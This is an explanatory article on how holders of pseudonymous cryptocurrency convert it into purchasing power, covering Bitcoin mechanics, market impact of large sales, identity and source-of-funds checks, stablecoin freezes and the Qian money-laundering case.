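# Converting pseudonymous cryptocurrency wealth into real-world purchasing power

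## How a person can own cryptocurrency without a name

A cryptocurrency is digital money with no bank or government in charge of it. Many independent computers keep a shared record of its ownership. Bitcoin, the first and still the largest cryptocurrency, began running in January 2009. *Bitcoin*, a nine-page paper by Satoshi Nakamoto, had set out the design a few months earlier, in 2008. The name is a pseudonym, and nobody has publicly established who used it. That person or group is the best-known anonymous holder of coins. About 20 million bitcoin now exist, out of a maximum of 21 million. At $45,000 each, roughly the price in early December 2026, they are worth about $900 billion.

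Someone can own bitcoin without giving a name as long as the coins only move within Bitcoin's own network. But people who sell houses, labour or computing time, and the banks that serve them, usually want to know who is paying and where the money came from. So an owner can have full control of a fortune and still find it hard to spend. The same problem now applies to some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which also hold and spend coins, as *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes.

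### One payment, from key to confirmed block

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob 0.2 bitcoin, or $9,000. Thousands of computers will verify her payment without knowing who she or Bob is (Antonopoulos and Harding, 2023, *Mastering Bitcoin, 3rd Edition*). The computers check arithmetic that starts with a secret number.

That number is Alice's private key, and her wallet made it. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys and derives addresses from them. The key is a random whole number between 1 and about 1.16 × 10^77. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Keys, Addresses*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, 256 coin tosses, written down as ones and zeros, would produce one. Nobody issues or registers the number, and the computer that generates it doesn't need an internet connection. The size of the range, which is within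 a factor of about a thousand of the number of atoms in the visible universe, keeps two people from ending up with the same key.

From the private key k the wallet calculates a public key K:

K = k × G

G is a fixed point, the same for every Bitcoin user, on the curve y² = x³ + 7, with arithmetic done on remainders after division by a very large prime number. "Multiplying" G by k means adding k copies of G together under a special rule for points on a curve. A computer does this in an instant, but no publicly known method can recover k from K in a practical amount of time. The wallet then runs the public key through two hash functions, which reduce any input to a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Alice's address is the final fingerprint written in letters and digits, though newer kinds of address differ in the details. She can show her address to anyone,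 and she can make as many others as she likes.

Bob makes an address in the same way and sends it to Alice, who can now write the transaction. Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, lists every transaction since 2009 instead of keeping account balances. Each transaction creates one or more "outputs", which are amounts that only the holder of a particular key can spend. Suppose Alice once received a single output of 1 bitcoin. An output must be spent whole, so her transaction uses it up and creates two new ones, 0.2 bitcoin for Bob's address and 0.7999 as change for a new address of her own. The remaining 0.0001 bitcoin, worth $4.50, is a fee for whoever records the payment.

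Her wallet signs all this with the private key, which never leaves the wallet. A digital signature is a number that only someone with the private key can calculate for this message, and that anyone can check with the public key. Because the signature covers Bob's address and the amount, nobody who passes the transaction along can redirect the money or change the sum.

A valid signature proves that Alice was able to spend the coin, but not that she hasn't already signed it over to somebody else. Banks deal with this "double-spending" by keeping the only authoritative record of payments. Nakamoto wanted to do without the bank, and reasoned that the only way to be sure an earlier payment doesn't exist is to know about all payments. So all payments are public, and the computers on the network (the nodes) need a way to agree on the order of payments.

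They agree through a contest. Alice's wallet broadcasts the transaction, and nodes check that the signature is valid, that she has not already spent the coin, and that the outputs do not exceed the input. Some nodes, called miners, gather waiting transactions into a block and try one number after another until the block's hash begins with enough zeros. The whole network takes about ten minutes on average to find such a number, which can then be checked with a single calculation. The winner broadcasts the block and collects its fees plus a reward of new coins, currently 3.125 bitcoin, or about $140,000. The other miners show that they accept the block by building the next one on top of it. Each block contains the previous block's hash, so anyone who wanted to alter Alice's payment later would have to redo the work for that block and every block since.

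Bob should still wait a little before he hands over goods. Nakamoto worked out how long, on the assumption that the payer is a cheat who secretly builds a rival chain in which the money goes back to the payer. Let q be the cheat's share of the network's computing power and p the honest share. If q is smaller than p, a cheat who is z blocks behind will ever catch up with probability (q/p)^z. While Bob waits for z blocks to follow the one with his payment, the cheat may have made some progress in secret, and Nakamoto modelled that progress as a Poisson variable with mean λ = zq/p. Putting the two together gives the chance that the cheat succeeds:

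P = 1 − Σ (λ^k e^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed over k from 0 to z

A cheat with a tenth of all computing power has about a 20% chance of reversing the payment after one further block, and a 0.02% chance after six, which take about an hour. With 30% of the power, the chance is still nearly 18% after five blocks, and Bob would have to wait for 24 to push it below one in a thousand. Each block therefore makes the payment harder to reverse but never completely final, and this protection depends on no hostile party controlling most of the computing power.

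An attacker powerful enough to rewrite the chain can take back their own recent payments but cannot spend Alice's remaining 0.7999 bitcoin. Spending it requires a signature from Alice's key, and honest nodes reject any block that contains a false signature.

### Why the key is as good as the coins

Nodes check that the signature is valid, but not who made it. They would accept the same signature from a thief who had copied Alice's key, an heir who had found it, or a program. According to the textbook, anyone with a copy of the key has control of the bitcoin. If Alice loses the only copy, the coins stay visible on the ledger but nobody can ever move them, because no one can reset the key.

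Holding one's own keys is called self-custody. Many owners prefer to leave their coins with a company, which holds the keys and owes them the coins, much as a bank owes its depositors. These customers have an account and a helpdesk, but they usually have to give their names, so wealth held without a name is nearly always in self-custody.

Commercial law has started to recognise this sort of control. The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a section of the state's commercial code, defines control of a digital record as the power to enjoy substantially all of its benefit, plus the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer the record. The person in control must also be able to identify themselves as having those powers, which they can do with a "cryptographic key" instead of a name. A person can control coins without rightfully owning them.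 A court can decide that stolen coins belong to the victim and order the thief to return them, but it cannot produce the signature needed to move them, so the order works only if the authorities can find the thief or seize the key.

Ordinary electronic money has to be held at an institution such as a bank. Marino and Juels call this a chokepoint, a step that payments must pass through, where the institution or the government that oversees it can watch, halt or freeze them. Alice's payment to Bob had no such step. The closest equivalent to a bank clerk is the miner, who can leave any transaction out of a block. Does this let a miner stop a payment altogether?

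There is decent evidence that filtering by mining pools (groups of miners who work together) has so far not stopped payments involving sanctioned addresses. *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks*, by the pseudonymous developer b10c (2025), compares the blocks that pools produced in late 2024 and early 2025 with the blocks they could have produced. It looks at payments involving addresses on the sanctions list of OFAC, the US Treasury office that names people and organisations with whom Americans may not deal. Of more than a hundred such payments, fifteen missed the first block they could have entered. Five had innocent explanations, such as arriving seconds before the block or losing out to transactions with higher fees. The other ten were missing from nine blocks, all produced by F2Pool, whose founder had confirmed in 2023 that it was running a filter. b10c infers from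 timing and fees that F2Pool was filtering again, but anyone can check on the ledger that all fifteen payments went through in later blocks soon afterwards.

In 2022, several of the services that pass blocks to the network of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, said they would comply with US sanctions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how people profit from the ordering of transactions, found that this delayed sanctioned transactions, which waited a median of 14.9 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for ordinary ones.

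One miner's refusal delays a payment by minutes or seconds, because the next miner wants the fee. Miners with most of the computing power could block the payment by refusing to build on any block that contained it, since their chain would outgrow the rest. b10c concedes that tougher regulation of mining pools might change the situation.

### Nameless, but in full view

Nakamoto (2008) announced Bitcoin's design to a cryptography mailing list in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, which listed "Participants can be anonymous" as one of its selling points. Most specialists would now say "pseudonymous" instead. An anonymous payment leaves nothing that ties it to the payer's other payments, as when a stranger buys a newspaper with coins. A pseudonymous payment carries a stable label that is not publicly tied to a legal name, and in Bitcoin that label is the address. Anyone with an internet connection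 can look up an address and see what it has received, what it has sent and what it still holds.

Nakamoto was more careful in the 2008 paper than in the announcement. A bank protects its customers' privacy by limiting who can see their transactions. Bitcoin publishes every transaction, so it protects privacy by leaving out the names instead. Nakamoto compared this to the tape of a stock exchange, which shows the time and size of every trade but not who made it, and advised users to take a new key pair for each payment. Nakamoto acknowledged that some transactions would still reveal that several addresses have one owner, and that a name attached to one address could then be linked to the others.

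The information that links an address to a name usually comes from outside the ledger. Cook (2025), in *Silent Payments*, gives the example of someone who posts a Bitcoin address on a website to collect donations. Anyone can then see whose address it is and which addresses donated to it. More often, people reveal their identity by buying something. *Protect your privacy*, a guide on the community website Bitcoin.org, says that people generally have to reveal who they are to receive goods or services, so addresses "cannot remain fully anonymous." If Bob ships Alice a $9,000 watch, he knows where she lives and which address paid for it. He can also see that the same transaction sent 0.7999 bitcoin to another address, and he may well guess that this is her change.

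The ledger is permanent and thousands of people have copies, so investigators can still examine a payment after witnesses have forgotten it and a bank may have destroyed its records. The Bitcoin.org guide warns that a payment nobody can trace today may become trivial to trace later, when methods improve or one new fact comes to light. An investigator needs only one slip to identify a holder, even if the holder made it years ago. Some smaller cryptocurrencies come closer to real anonymity by hiding the amounts and the parties, but most large fortunes are not in those.

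### The parties a holder meets on the way out

Between the ledger and the shops stand several kinds of business, which matter a great deal from here on.

An exchange is a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency, and often holds its customers' coins for them. A bank is needed when someone wants that money in an account. An over-the-counter (OTC) broker trades directly with a client instead of through an exchange's public list of offers, and typically handles sums large enough to move the market price if traded publicly. Any of these can be an off-ramp, which is a business or person that a holder uses to turn coins into banknotes or money in a bank account. The conversion is called a cash-out.

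Stablecoin issuers run tokens that are meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Their coins move between addresses much as bitcoin do, but with an important exception to what the previous pages described. As *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) explains, the issuers of the two main dollar tokens, USDC and USDT, are identifiable companies that have to obey sanctions law, and the programs behind their tokens let them blacklist an address, after which every transfer from it fails. The holder still has the key, and the key no longer opens anything. (The freeze is itself a transaction that has to get into a block, so a quick holder's transfer can arrive first.)

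Finally, a mixer pools many users' coins so that an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. People use it to obscure where their coins came from before exchanging them for dollars elsewhere.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2013 guidance, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit treated "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, which have legal duties, but not ordinary users. Alice could hold and spend her coins without registering, but the company that bought them from her for dollars had to meet those duties. The government thus left the ledger largely alone and put its checks where coins were exchanged for conventional money.

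Sending coins takes a signature and one miner who wants the fee. The recipient cannot decline the payment. Two of the fifteen payments that b10c examined carried 600 satoshis, about 27 cents at the current price, to addresses on the sanctions list. Buying something also requires a seller to part with a house, a week's work or a sum in dollars, and the seller can ask for a name first or refuse.

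## What it means for coins to buy things

After paying Bob, Alice has 0.7999 bitcoin left. At $45,000 per bitcoin, that is worth about $36,000, and she could sell it on an exchange for nearly that much. Someone with a million bitcoin could not sell them all at that price for $45 billion, because there are not enough buyers willing to pay it.

The market value of a holding is the number of coins multiplied by the price of the latest trade. Its purchasing power is what the holder can get for it in goods, work and spendable money. The two differ partly because the latest price holds only for a tiny sale, as Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012) point out in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*. Selling pushes the price down, so 10% of a company is worth less than ten times as much as 1% of it. Market value also does not depend on who holds the coins. Two people with 1,000 bitcoin each are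 equally rich by that measure, even if one has a bank account and the other is on a sanctions list.

### Four routes from coins to goods

The most obvious route is to sell the coins for money in a bank account. The holder needs a buyer with dollars, usually found through an exchange or an over-the-counter broker, and a bank willing to receive the payment. Nearly every seller accepts bank money, so this route gives the holder access to the most goods, but it also involves the firms that ask the most questions.

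A holder can instead borrow against the coins. The lender pays out dollars, takes the coins as security and returns them when the borrower repays. Lenders can put little trust in an unidentified borrower's promise to repay, so they need control of the coins and must be able to sell them quickly if the price drops. They also lend only part of the coins' value to protect against a price drop, but the coins can still become worth less than the loan. Daodu (2026), in *Could Satoshi's Bitcoin Become the Market's Biggest Supply Shock?*, put the price on 4 December 2026 at 59.8% below its October 2025 record. A loan of half the coins' value at the record would by then have exceeded what they were worth. Lenders' funds are also limited. Galaxy Digital, a large American dealer in digital assets, had an average of $1.8 billion on loan in the third quarter of 2025. Someone with a million bitcoin would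 need two and a half times that amount to borrow just a tenth of their value.

The third route is to pay a seller who accepts coins, as Bob did for the watch, and as some sellers of digital services now do when the customer is an AI agent. The holder needs no bank, but the seller has to pay wages, taxes and suppliers in ordinary money, and so will often take the coins to an exchange, which may ask where they came from. Until then the seller risks a fall in the coins' price, which can be serious. Bitcoin lost 13.66% on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Bitcoin (BTC)/Tether (USDT) Volume Hits $6.836 Billion* (2026). A buyer of a house also usually has to put some name in the property register, even when paying in coins.

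Finally, the holder can pay people in coins for their work. The workers must be willing to rely on an employer they may not be able to identify and could hardly sue for unpaid wages. The holder, in turn, would have to give a name to sue over undelivered work. An employee can do things that a nameless holder cannot, such as sign a lease, but the holder then depends on the employee's honesty.

When shops and workers accept coins, they take on the holder's task of converting the coins into ordinary money, unless they can find someone else who wants them.

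### What the holder ends up with

A simple sum covers the main deductions:

Net purchasing power = market value − loss from the fall in price − intermediary's discount − expected loss from seizure or theft

Caccioli and colleagues describe the loss from the fall in price. The intermediary's discount is whatever the exchange, broker or lender keeps, and it grows if the broker suspects that the coins come from a crime. The expected loss is the chance of losing the money multiplied by the amount at stake, so a 2% chance of losing $1 million counts as $20,000. The money can be lost if a thief copies the key, a broker keeps the coins without paying, or a court or stablecoin issuer freezes the proceeds. Taxes also reduce the proceeds, as they do when someone sells shares or a house.

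The percentages in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose two people each hold 100 bitcoin with a market value of $4.5 million. Selling that much lowers the price slightly, which costs each of them only about $1,300. One holder has an ordinary exchange account, pays a 0.5% fee and runs a 1% risk of losing the rest, for an expected value of about $4.43 million. The other has to use a dealer who keeps 20%, and runs a 10% risk of losing what remains, for an expected value of about $3.24 million.

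Expected loss is a crude measure because a seizure takes everything or nothing, and someone who might also go to prison will not be content with a gamble that pays well on average. The deductions also affect one another, since a dealer who asks fewer questions is likely to charge more. But the loss from the fall in price can be considered separately, because an owner with a passport and a clean record would lose just as much.

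### The square-root law

Buyers on an exchange post bids, which state how much they want and the price they will pay. On 6 December 2026, with bitcoin at $44,381, the displayed bids on Binance, one of the largest exchanges, totaled about $7.41 million, according to a snapshot in EconoTimes' *Binance Spot Bitcoin Order Book Shows $1.24 Million Bid Surplus* (2026). A block of 80,000 bitcoin is worth nearly 500 times as much as those bids. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Market Depth Falls Nearly 38%* (2026) reported that in November, orders within 1% of the market price were worth nearly 38% less than at their 2026 high.

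So a large seller has to split the sale into many small ones and wait for new buyers to turn up in between. Researchers call the whole series a metaorder, and have found that its effect on the price roughly follows a square root:

I ≈ Y · σ · √(Q/V)

- I is the impact, the average change in price between the start and the end of the metaorder, as a fraction of the starting price.
- Q is the total amount sold (or bought).
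- V is the amount that the whole market trades in a day.
- σ is the daily volatility, roughly the size of a normal day's price movement.
- Y is a constant, usually not far from 1, that researchers estimate from past trades.

A sale four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as far. The speed of the sale matters surprisingly little. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it is being filled and the other 1%. Both have essentially the same impact. Researchers still dispute why the law holds, and without an agreed explanation it is hard to know how well it applies beyond the trades in which it has been observed.

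*A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin* (Donier and Bonart, 2014) found that impact in bitcoin also grew with the square root of metaorder size, across a ten-thousandfold range of sizes. Y averaged 0.9, close to its value in stock and futures markets, though it varied a good deal from day to day (standard deviation 0.35). The study had unusually good data from an anonymous source, a record of 13 million trades on Mt. Gox, the dominant exchange of the time, from August 2011 to November 2013, with a number in place of each trader's name. Donier and Bonart grouped each trader's successive purchases or sales into metaorders, starting a new one after about an hour of inactivity or a change of direction. They then compared the first and last prices of each of the more than one million metaorders.

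Mt. Gox's fee of 0.6% per trade kept out most of the fast professional traders found in other markets, so the square-root law does not seem to depend on them. But most of the orders were small and quick, and 61% consisted of a single trade. The law also failed when one trader accounted for nearly all the volume, with impact becoming unusually high. When heavy one-sided buying or selling lasted too long, impact began to grow in proportion to the amount traded instead of its square root.

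Evidence from other markets mostly agrees. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) finds the same shape on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, even for the individual small orders that make up a metaorder. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, finds that a square root fits much better than a straight line or a logarithm for Apple shares.

The newest cryptocurrency data fit the square-root law less well. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) studies Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain and trades futures (contracts that follow a coin's price). Traders there can announce a metaorder in advance or keep it private, and no single square-root curve fits both groups. For a sale of 16% of a day's volume at 3% volatility, the paper's fitted curves predict a price fall of less than 0.3%, about a quarter of what the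 standard law predicts. Orders that large were rare in the sample, so this is only weak evidence that the law overstates how far big sales push down the price.

### From 100 coins to a million

Caccioli and colleagues also work out what a seller loses over the whole sale. The first coins go at nearly the full price and only the last ones suffer the full impact. Adding up the proceeds coin by coin gives

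proceeds = p · Q · (1 − ⅔ · I)

where p is the price before the sale. The average loss is thus two thirds of the final fall.

The table uses Y = 1, a daily volatility of 3%, a daily volume of 500,000 bitcoin and a price of $45,000. The 1,023,352 bitcoin in the last row are one estimate of Satoshi Nakamoto's holding.

| Coins sold | Share of one day's volume | Market value | Fall in price by the end | Seller's loss from the fall |
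|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | $4.5 million | 0.04% | $1,300 |
| 80,000 | 16% | $3.6 billion | 1.2% | $29 million |
| 1,023,352 | 205% | $46 billion | 4.3% | $1.3 billion |

The inputs for volume and volatility suit a fairly calm market. In early December 2026, Coingecko's *Bitcoin Price* page showed $92.9 billion of trading in 24 hours, or about 2.06 million bitcoin. Quadrupling the volume would on its own halve the price impact, but volume that high usually comes with high volatility. With a volume of 2.06 million coins and a volatility of 10%, selling 80,000 coins would lower the price by about 2%.

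The 1.2% figure is already near the limit of what the evidence supports. Caccioli and colleagues give 20% of volume as a typical upper limit for the formula, while Bouchaud and colleagues say researchers normally observe the law up to about 10%. A sale of 1,023,352 bitcoin would be twice an entire day's volume, far above both figures.

The holder would have to spread such a sale over many days, and the formula is of little help in estimating the combined effect. Suppose the holder sold 100,000 bitcoin a day, a fifth of the daily volume, for just over ten days. Each day's selling would lower the price by about 1.3%. If the price recovered completely every night, it would never be down by much more than that. If it did not recover at all, the total fall would be roughly 13%. Caccioli and colleagues expect impacts to add up in this way once a sale goes on for long enough. Donier and Bonart,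 however, saw the price return almost to its starting point after isolated orders, meaning those that did not coincide with a general move by other traders. But other traders would almost certainly react to a famous fortune being sold over ten days.

The larger omission is how other traders would react to the coins moving. The law is based on averages across orders whose owners other traders mostly could not identify. Nakamoto's coins are among the most closely watched on the ledger, and anyone could see them move before the first sale. Traders would have to guess whether Nakamoto had returned or a thief had found a way to compute the keys, and many would sell before finding out.

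In early December 2026, the possibility of such a theft pushed down the price of bitcoin. Discoveries by AI companies had raised doubts about the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies, and Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, warned that all of Nakamoto's coins could be stolen. Daodu reports that bitcoin lost 15.4% in a week, although nobody had demonstrated a practical attack on it. International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026) also attributes the fall largely to the news about AI and cryptography.

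On the night of 4 December, the price fell from about $47,500 to below $42,000 in half an hour. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Falls Below $42,000* (2026) repeats CoinDesk's count of $8.3 billion in net futures selling since the previous morning, against $349 million in trades of actual bitcoin. Most of that selling came from people betting on the price, which did not require anyone to give up a coin. The fall was more than twice the 4.3% in the table. News that Nakamoto's coins had actually moved could plausibly lower the price more than the sale itself, and the holder would bear that loss on every unsold coin.

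### Galaxy Digital's sale of 80,000 early coins

In July 2025 somebody sold 80,000 bitcoin that they had received in April and May 2011 and left in eight wallets for 14 years. According to ForkLog's *Galaxy Confirms Sale of 80,000 Satoshi-Era Bitcoins*, all 80,009 moved on 4 July, and people who follow the ledger began to argue about who owned them. About half went to Galaxy on 15 July and the rest three days later, according to The Block's *Galaxy Digital appears to offload bitcoin worth billions from OG whale trove*. By 25 July roughly 61,700 appeared to have reached exchanges such as Binance, Bitstamp and OKX.

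Galaxy Digital announced in *Galaxy Executes One of the Largest Notional Bitcoin Transactions Ever* (2025) that it had sold more than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $9 billion, for a "Satoshi-era investor" as part of the investor's estate planning. The company did not publish the investor's name, but it evidently knew who the investor was.

The Block reported that the price fell 3%, to just under $115,000, and ForkLog reported a recovery to about $117,300. The fall is larger than the 1.2% in the table, but 3% is also the normal daily move assumed there, so the sale may have caused all of the fall or very little of it. Some of the impact may have come earlier, since traders had been watching these coins for three weeks. Fortune (2025) described speculation that long-term holders were selling, and reported that the price on 25 July was 5.7% below the record set on 14 July. If the sale caused that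 entire drop, the client would still have kept about 96% of the starting value by the two-thirds rule, before Galaxy's fee, which the company did not disclose.

The timing helped because Bitcoin was close to its record and companies that collect it as an investment were buying. Galaxy reported strong business with them in the same quarter. A year later Strategy, the best known of these companies, was selling, with a $216 million sale that Fortune (2026) called its largest ever. The market could still absorb coins on a large scale in December 2026, when the price was falling hard but there were still buyers. Basis Desk's *Crypto capitulation deepens as AI security alarms trigger cryptographic overhaul* (2026) reports that investors moved nearly 133,000 bitcoin to exchanges on 4 December, though not everyone who sends coins to an exchange sells them.

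The size of a holding alone is a modest obstacle for an owner who can identify themselves. Tens of thousands of bitcoin can probably be sold within weeks at a cost of a few percent. The cost of selling a million is unknown, and it could be very large if the sale frightened other holders. But if the news halved the price and the selling took off another 13%, an owner who sold all million coins at that lowest price would still receive about $20 billion.

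The owner of a large fortune has fewer people to deal with. Alice could sell her 0.7999 bitcoin to a neighbour for banknotes. An owner of 80,000 bitcoin needs a firm that can sell billions of dollars' worth of coins to buyers around the world, and that firm must itself answer to banks and regulators. Galaxy's client could tell the firm who they were and why they were selling.

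## Identity and source-of-funds checks

Galaxy's client had to satisfy the firm about who they were and how they came to have 80,000 bitcoin. Financial law treats these as separate questions. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who the customer is, and a source-of-funds check establishes where the money came from. A genuine passport proves the customer's identity but doesn't show whether the money came from a crime such as drug dealing.

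### Named or nameless, clean or criminal

A customer can pass the identity check, the source-of-funds check, both or neither, so there are four kinds of holder. A holder counts as named if the firm handling the coins knows who they are, even if the public does not.

| | Clean coins | Criminal coins |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | Galaxy Digital's client, who sold 80,000 bitcoin in July 2025 | Alexander Surin, whose exchange account British prosecutors froze in 2022 |
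| Nameless holder | No documented large cash-out; Satoshi Nakamoto's coins come closest | Whoever moved about 4,500 bitcoin out of Zhimin Qian's wallets in 2021 |

Galaxy evidently accepted its client's account of where the coins came from, though nobody outside the firm can check it. Surin kept his bitcoin at Coinbase, a large American exchange. EMM Legal's *A Load of Bull(ion)* describes how prosecutors obtained a freezing order in June 2022, after a drug-dealing investigation, and later won their claim to £3.5 million in bitcoin without a full trial. Coinbase controlled the keys, so the court did not need Surin's help.

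Qian ran a huge investment fraud in China and fled to Britain, where police seized her devices in 2018. On 30 May 2021 somebody moved 4,000 of her bitcoin, and nearly 500 more followed a few days later. Her assistant's trial included no evidence about who moved them, according to *The mystery of the Hampstead mansion and the £1.4bn bitcoin haul*, a Financial Times article based mainly on the court evidence and reposted by Today in the Markets.

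The remaining cell may be empty because an honest owner who wants billions of dollars has good reason to identify themselves to at least one firm. An anonymous holder would also struggle to show that the coins were lawfully obtained. The ledger can show that somebody mined a coin in 2009, but not who holds the key today, so a firm can't fully verify the source of funds until it knows who the owner is.

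### From a deposit to dollars

Suppose Carol wants to sell 100 bitcoin, worth $4.5 million, that belong to a small company she owns. The details vary by country, but a large exchange will take roughly these steps.

Carol first gives her legal name, date of birth, address and usually the number of an identity document, and the exchange checks these against the document or independent records. The exchange also keeps a lot of information that she didn't enter. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) lists IP addresses, device fingerprints and activity logs among the records that investigators can obtain through legal process. Once Carol deposits coins, the exchange can also connect her name with the blockchain address they came from.

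Because the account is for a company, the exchange also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Otherwise, anyone could hide their identity by registering a company. If Carol were only holding the shares for a cousin, the exchange would need the cousin's name.

The exchange then screens the names against sanctions lists and lists of politicians and their close relatives, who carry a higher risk of bribery. It also runs the deposit through blockchain analytics software, which estimates how much of the coins' history involves crime. It repeats these checks later, since new names may be added to the lists.

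For $4.5 million, the exchange will then want evidence of where the coins came from. If Carol bought them on an exchange, bank statements and trading records would be enough. Firms often distinguish between the source of funds, which concerns this deposit, and the source of wealth, which concerns how the customer became rich. If Carol paid about $1,000 for her 100 bitcoin in 2012, she could have bought them with an ordinary salary, and the rise in price accounts for the rest of their value. But if she paid a stranger in banknotes, she may have no evidence of the purchase.

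The "travel rule" also requires financial firms to obtain, keep and send specified details of the payer and the recipient when they transfer value. If Carol's coins arrive from another exchange, that exchange must send her details with them. If they arrive from her own wallet, there is no sending firm, so the receiving exchange has to ask Carol for the details. It may also want her to prove that the wallet is hers, for example by signing a message with its private key.

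If these checks raise suspicion, the exchange must file a suspicious-activity report with the authorities, and it generally may not tell Carol. Depending on the country and the suspicion, it may complete the sale, refuse it or hold the money while it waits for instructions. Carol may not be able to tell whether a delay is caused by missing paperwork or a police inquiry. If the sale goes through, the dollars still have to reach a bank, which makes its own checks and need not accept the exchange's conclusions.

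### The law in late 2026

In the US, most of these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations. An exchange must register with FinCEN, the Treasury unit whose 2013 guidance brought exchanges under the rules. It must also run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records, report suspicious activity and follow the travel rule for transfers above a set amount. The specific rule on beneficial owners covers banks and securities brokers but not money transmitters, the category most exchanges belong to. No general rule requires proof of the origin of every deposit. Exchanges ask anyway, because they can't recognise suspicious activity without knowing what is normal for a customer, and because their banks expect it.

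Founders can face penalties personally. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, pleaded guilty in 2022 to breaking the Act by failing to maintain an adequate programme. President Trump later pardoned him, according to the Financial Times' *Pardoned crypto tycoon gives £20mn to UK maths and physics institute* (2026).

EU law leaves firms less discretion. Since 30 December 2024, the travel rule has covered transfers of any size between cryptocurrency firms. For larger transfers to or from a customer's own wallet, the firm must also check that the wallet belongs to the customer. Since July 2026, when the last transitional permissions expired, firms have needed authorisation under the EU's cryptocurrency regulation to serve customers there.

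An EU regulation against money laundering will ban anonymous accounts from 10 July 2027. European exchanges already have to identify their customers, so the bigger change is the ban on accounts that disguise transactions, including through coins designed for privacy. The ban does not cover wallet software whose supplier has no control over the coins. Alice can therefore keep holding her 0.7999 bitcoin anonymously, but a European company can't hold it anonymously for her. The regulation will also require firms to look further into the source of a customer's funds and wealth when the risk is high.

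The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards that most countries' laws follow. In its July 2026 survey, 91 of the 109 countries and territories that answered questions on the travel rule had passed a law to implement it (FATF, 2026). That share, 83%, was up from 73% a year earlier, partly because fewer countries and territories answered. The number with a law grew only from 85 to 91.

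Enforcement lags well behind legislation. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law, 55 had never issued a finding or directive or taken any other action against a firm over the rule. (That is 60%, although the update's summary gives the share as "almost half".) The other 36 had acted at least once; FATF counts 205 jurisdictions worldwide. The enforcement figures are also self-reported by governments. Outside assessors examined 149 jurisdictions on the cryptocurrency standards as a whole and rated one fully compliant, 51 largely compliant and the rest partly compliant or worse.

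FATF suggests that many of these laws are too new for anyone to have enforced them. A count of countries may also exaggerate the gap, because it gives a tiny state the same weight as the US. In a press release, FATF (2026) estimates that the jurisdictions it tracks as important markets account for about 97% of the global market. But an exchange based in a lax country can serve customers in strict ones, and only about a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules require a licence from certain firms abroad as well as from firms based there.

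In the survey, 21 governments instead ban cryptocurrency businesses outright, and another 12 ban some of their activities. A ban removes the licensed firms that would have checked customers' identities and sources of funds, but it does little about unlicensed firms unless someone looks for them.

### How issuers freeze stablecoins

A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens by blacklisting the address that holds them, even if the holder has never opened an account. Tether, which issues USDT, the largest dollar token, can also remove an address from the blacklist, or destroy the tokens there and create the same amount for a victim or a government-controlled wallet. Destroying and reissuing tokens amounts to a seizure and usually follows a court's authorisation.

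Tether freezes addresses mostly at the request of police and prosecutors, who don't always need a court order. Since December 2023 it has also frozen addresses on the US sanctions list without waiting for a request, starting with a batch of 161. It also works with the Tron blockchain and the analytics company TRM Labs in a joint unit that had helped freeze more than $300 million by October 2025.

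Tether has frozen several billion dollars since 2023. In 2025 it blacklisted 4,163 addresses on Ethereum and Tron holding about $1.26 billion, and destroyed about $698 million of that. Three quarters of the money frozen that year was in 275 addresses that each held more than $1 million. About 1,400 addresses were empty, presumably in some cases because their owners had moved the money before the freeze.

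The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes full effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to run anti-money-laundering programmes and to be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens. FATF reports that a financial conglomerate with links to criminal networks has been developing its own stablecoin, meant to resist freezing. Tether could not freeze such a token, but its holder would still need to find someone willing to exchange it for dollars.

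Nobody can blacklist bitcoin this way, but its holders risk a freeze when they swap it for dollar tokens, as many do on the way to a bank account.

### Qian and Wen's London houses

Qian's company took the equivalent of about £4.6 billion from more than 128,000 Chinese investors between 2014 and 2017. It paid much of this back, but she and her partners siphoned off a large amount, and she put some of it into bitcoin. According to the judge's remarks at her sentencing, she held about 70,000 bitcoin, then worth £305 million, when she reached Britain in September 2017 (*Rex v Zhimin Qian and Seng Hok Ling*, Southwark Crown Court, 2025). She had a false identity, Yadi Zhang, and spoke little English.

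She hired Jian Wen, a British citizen working in a Chinese takeaway, as her assistant, and within weeks the two were living in a rented house in Hampstead. Wen's name went on the paperwork. Between autumn 2017 and late 2018, Wen tried to buy London properties for £4.5 million, £23.5 million and £12.5 million. Her declared earnings made her an implausible buyer. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS, 2024) puts them at £12,800 in 2015 and £5,979 in 2016, each less than one month's rent on the Hampstead house.

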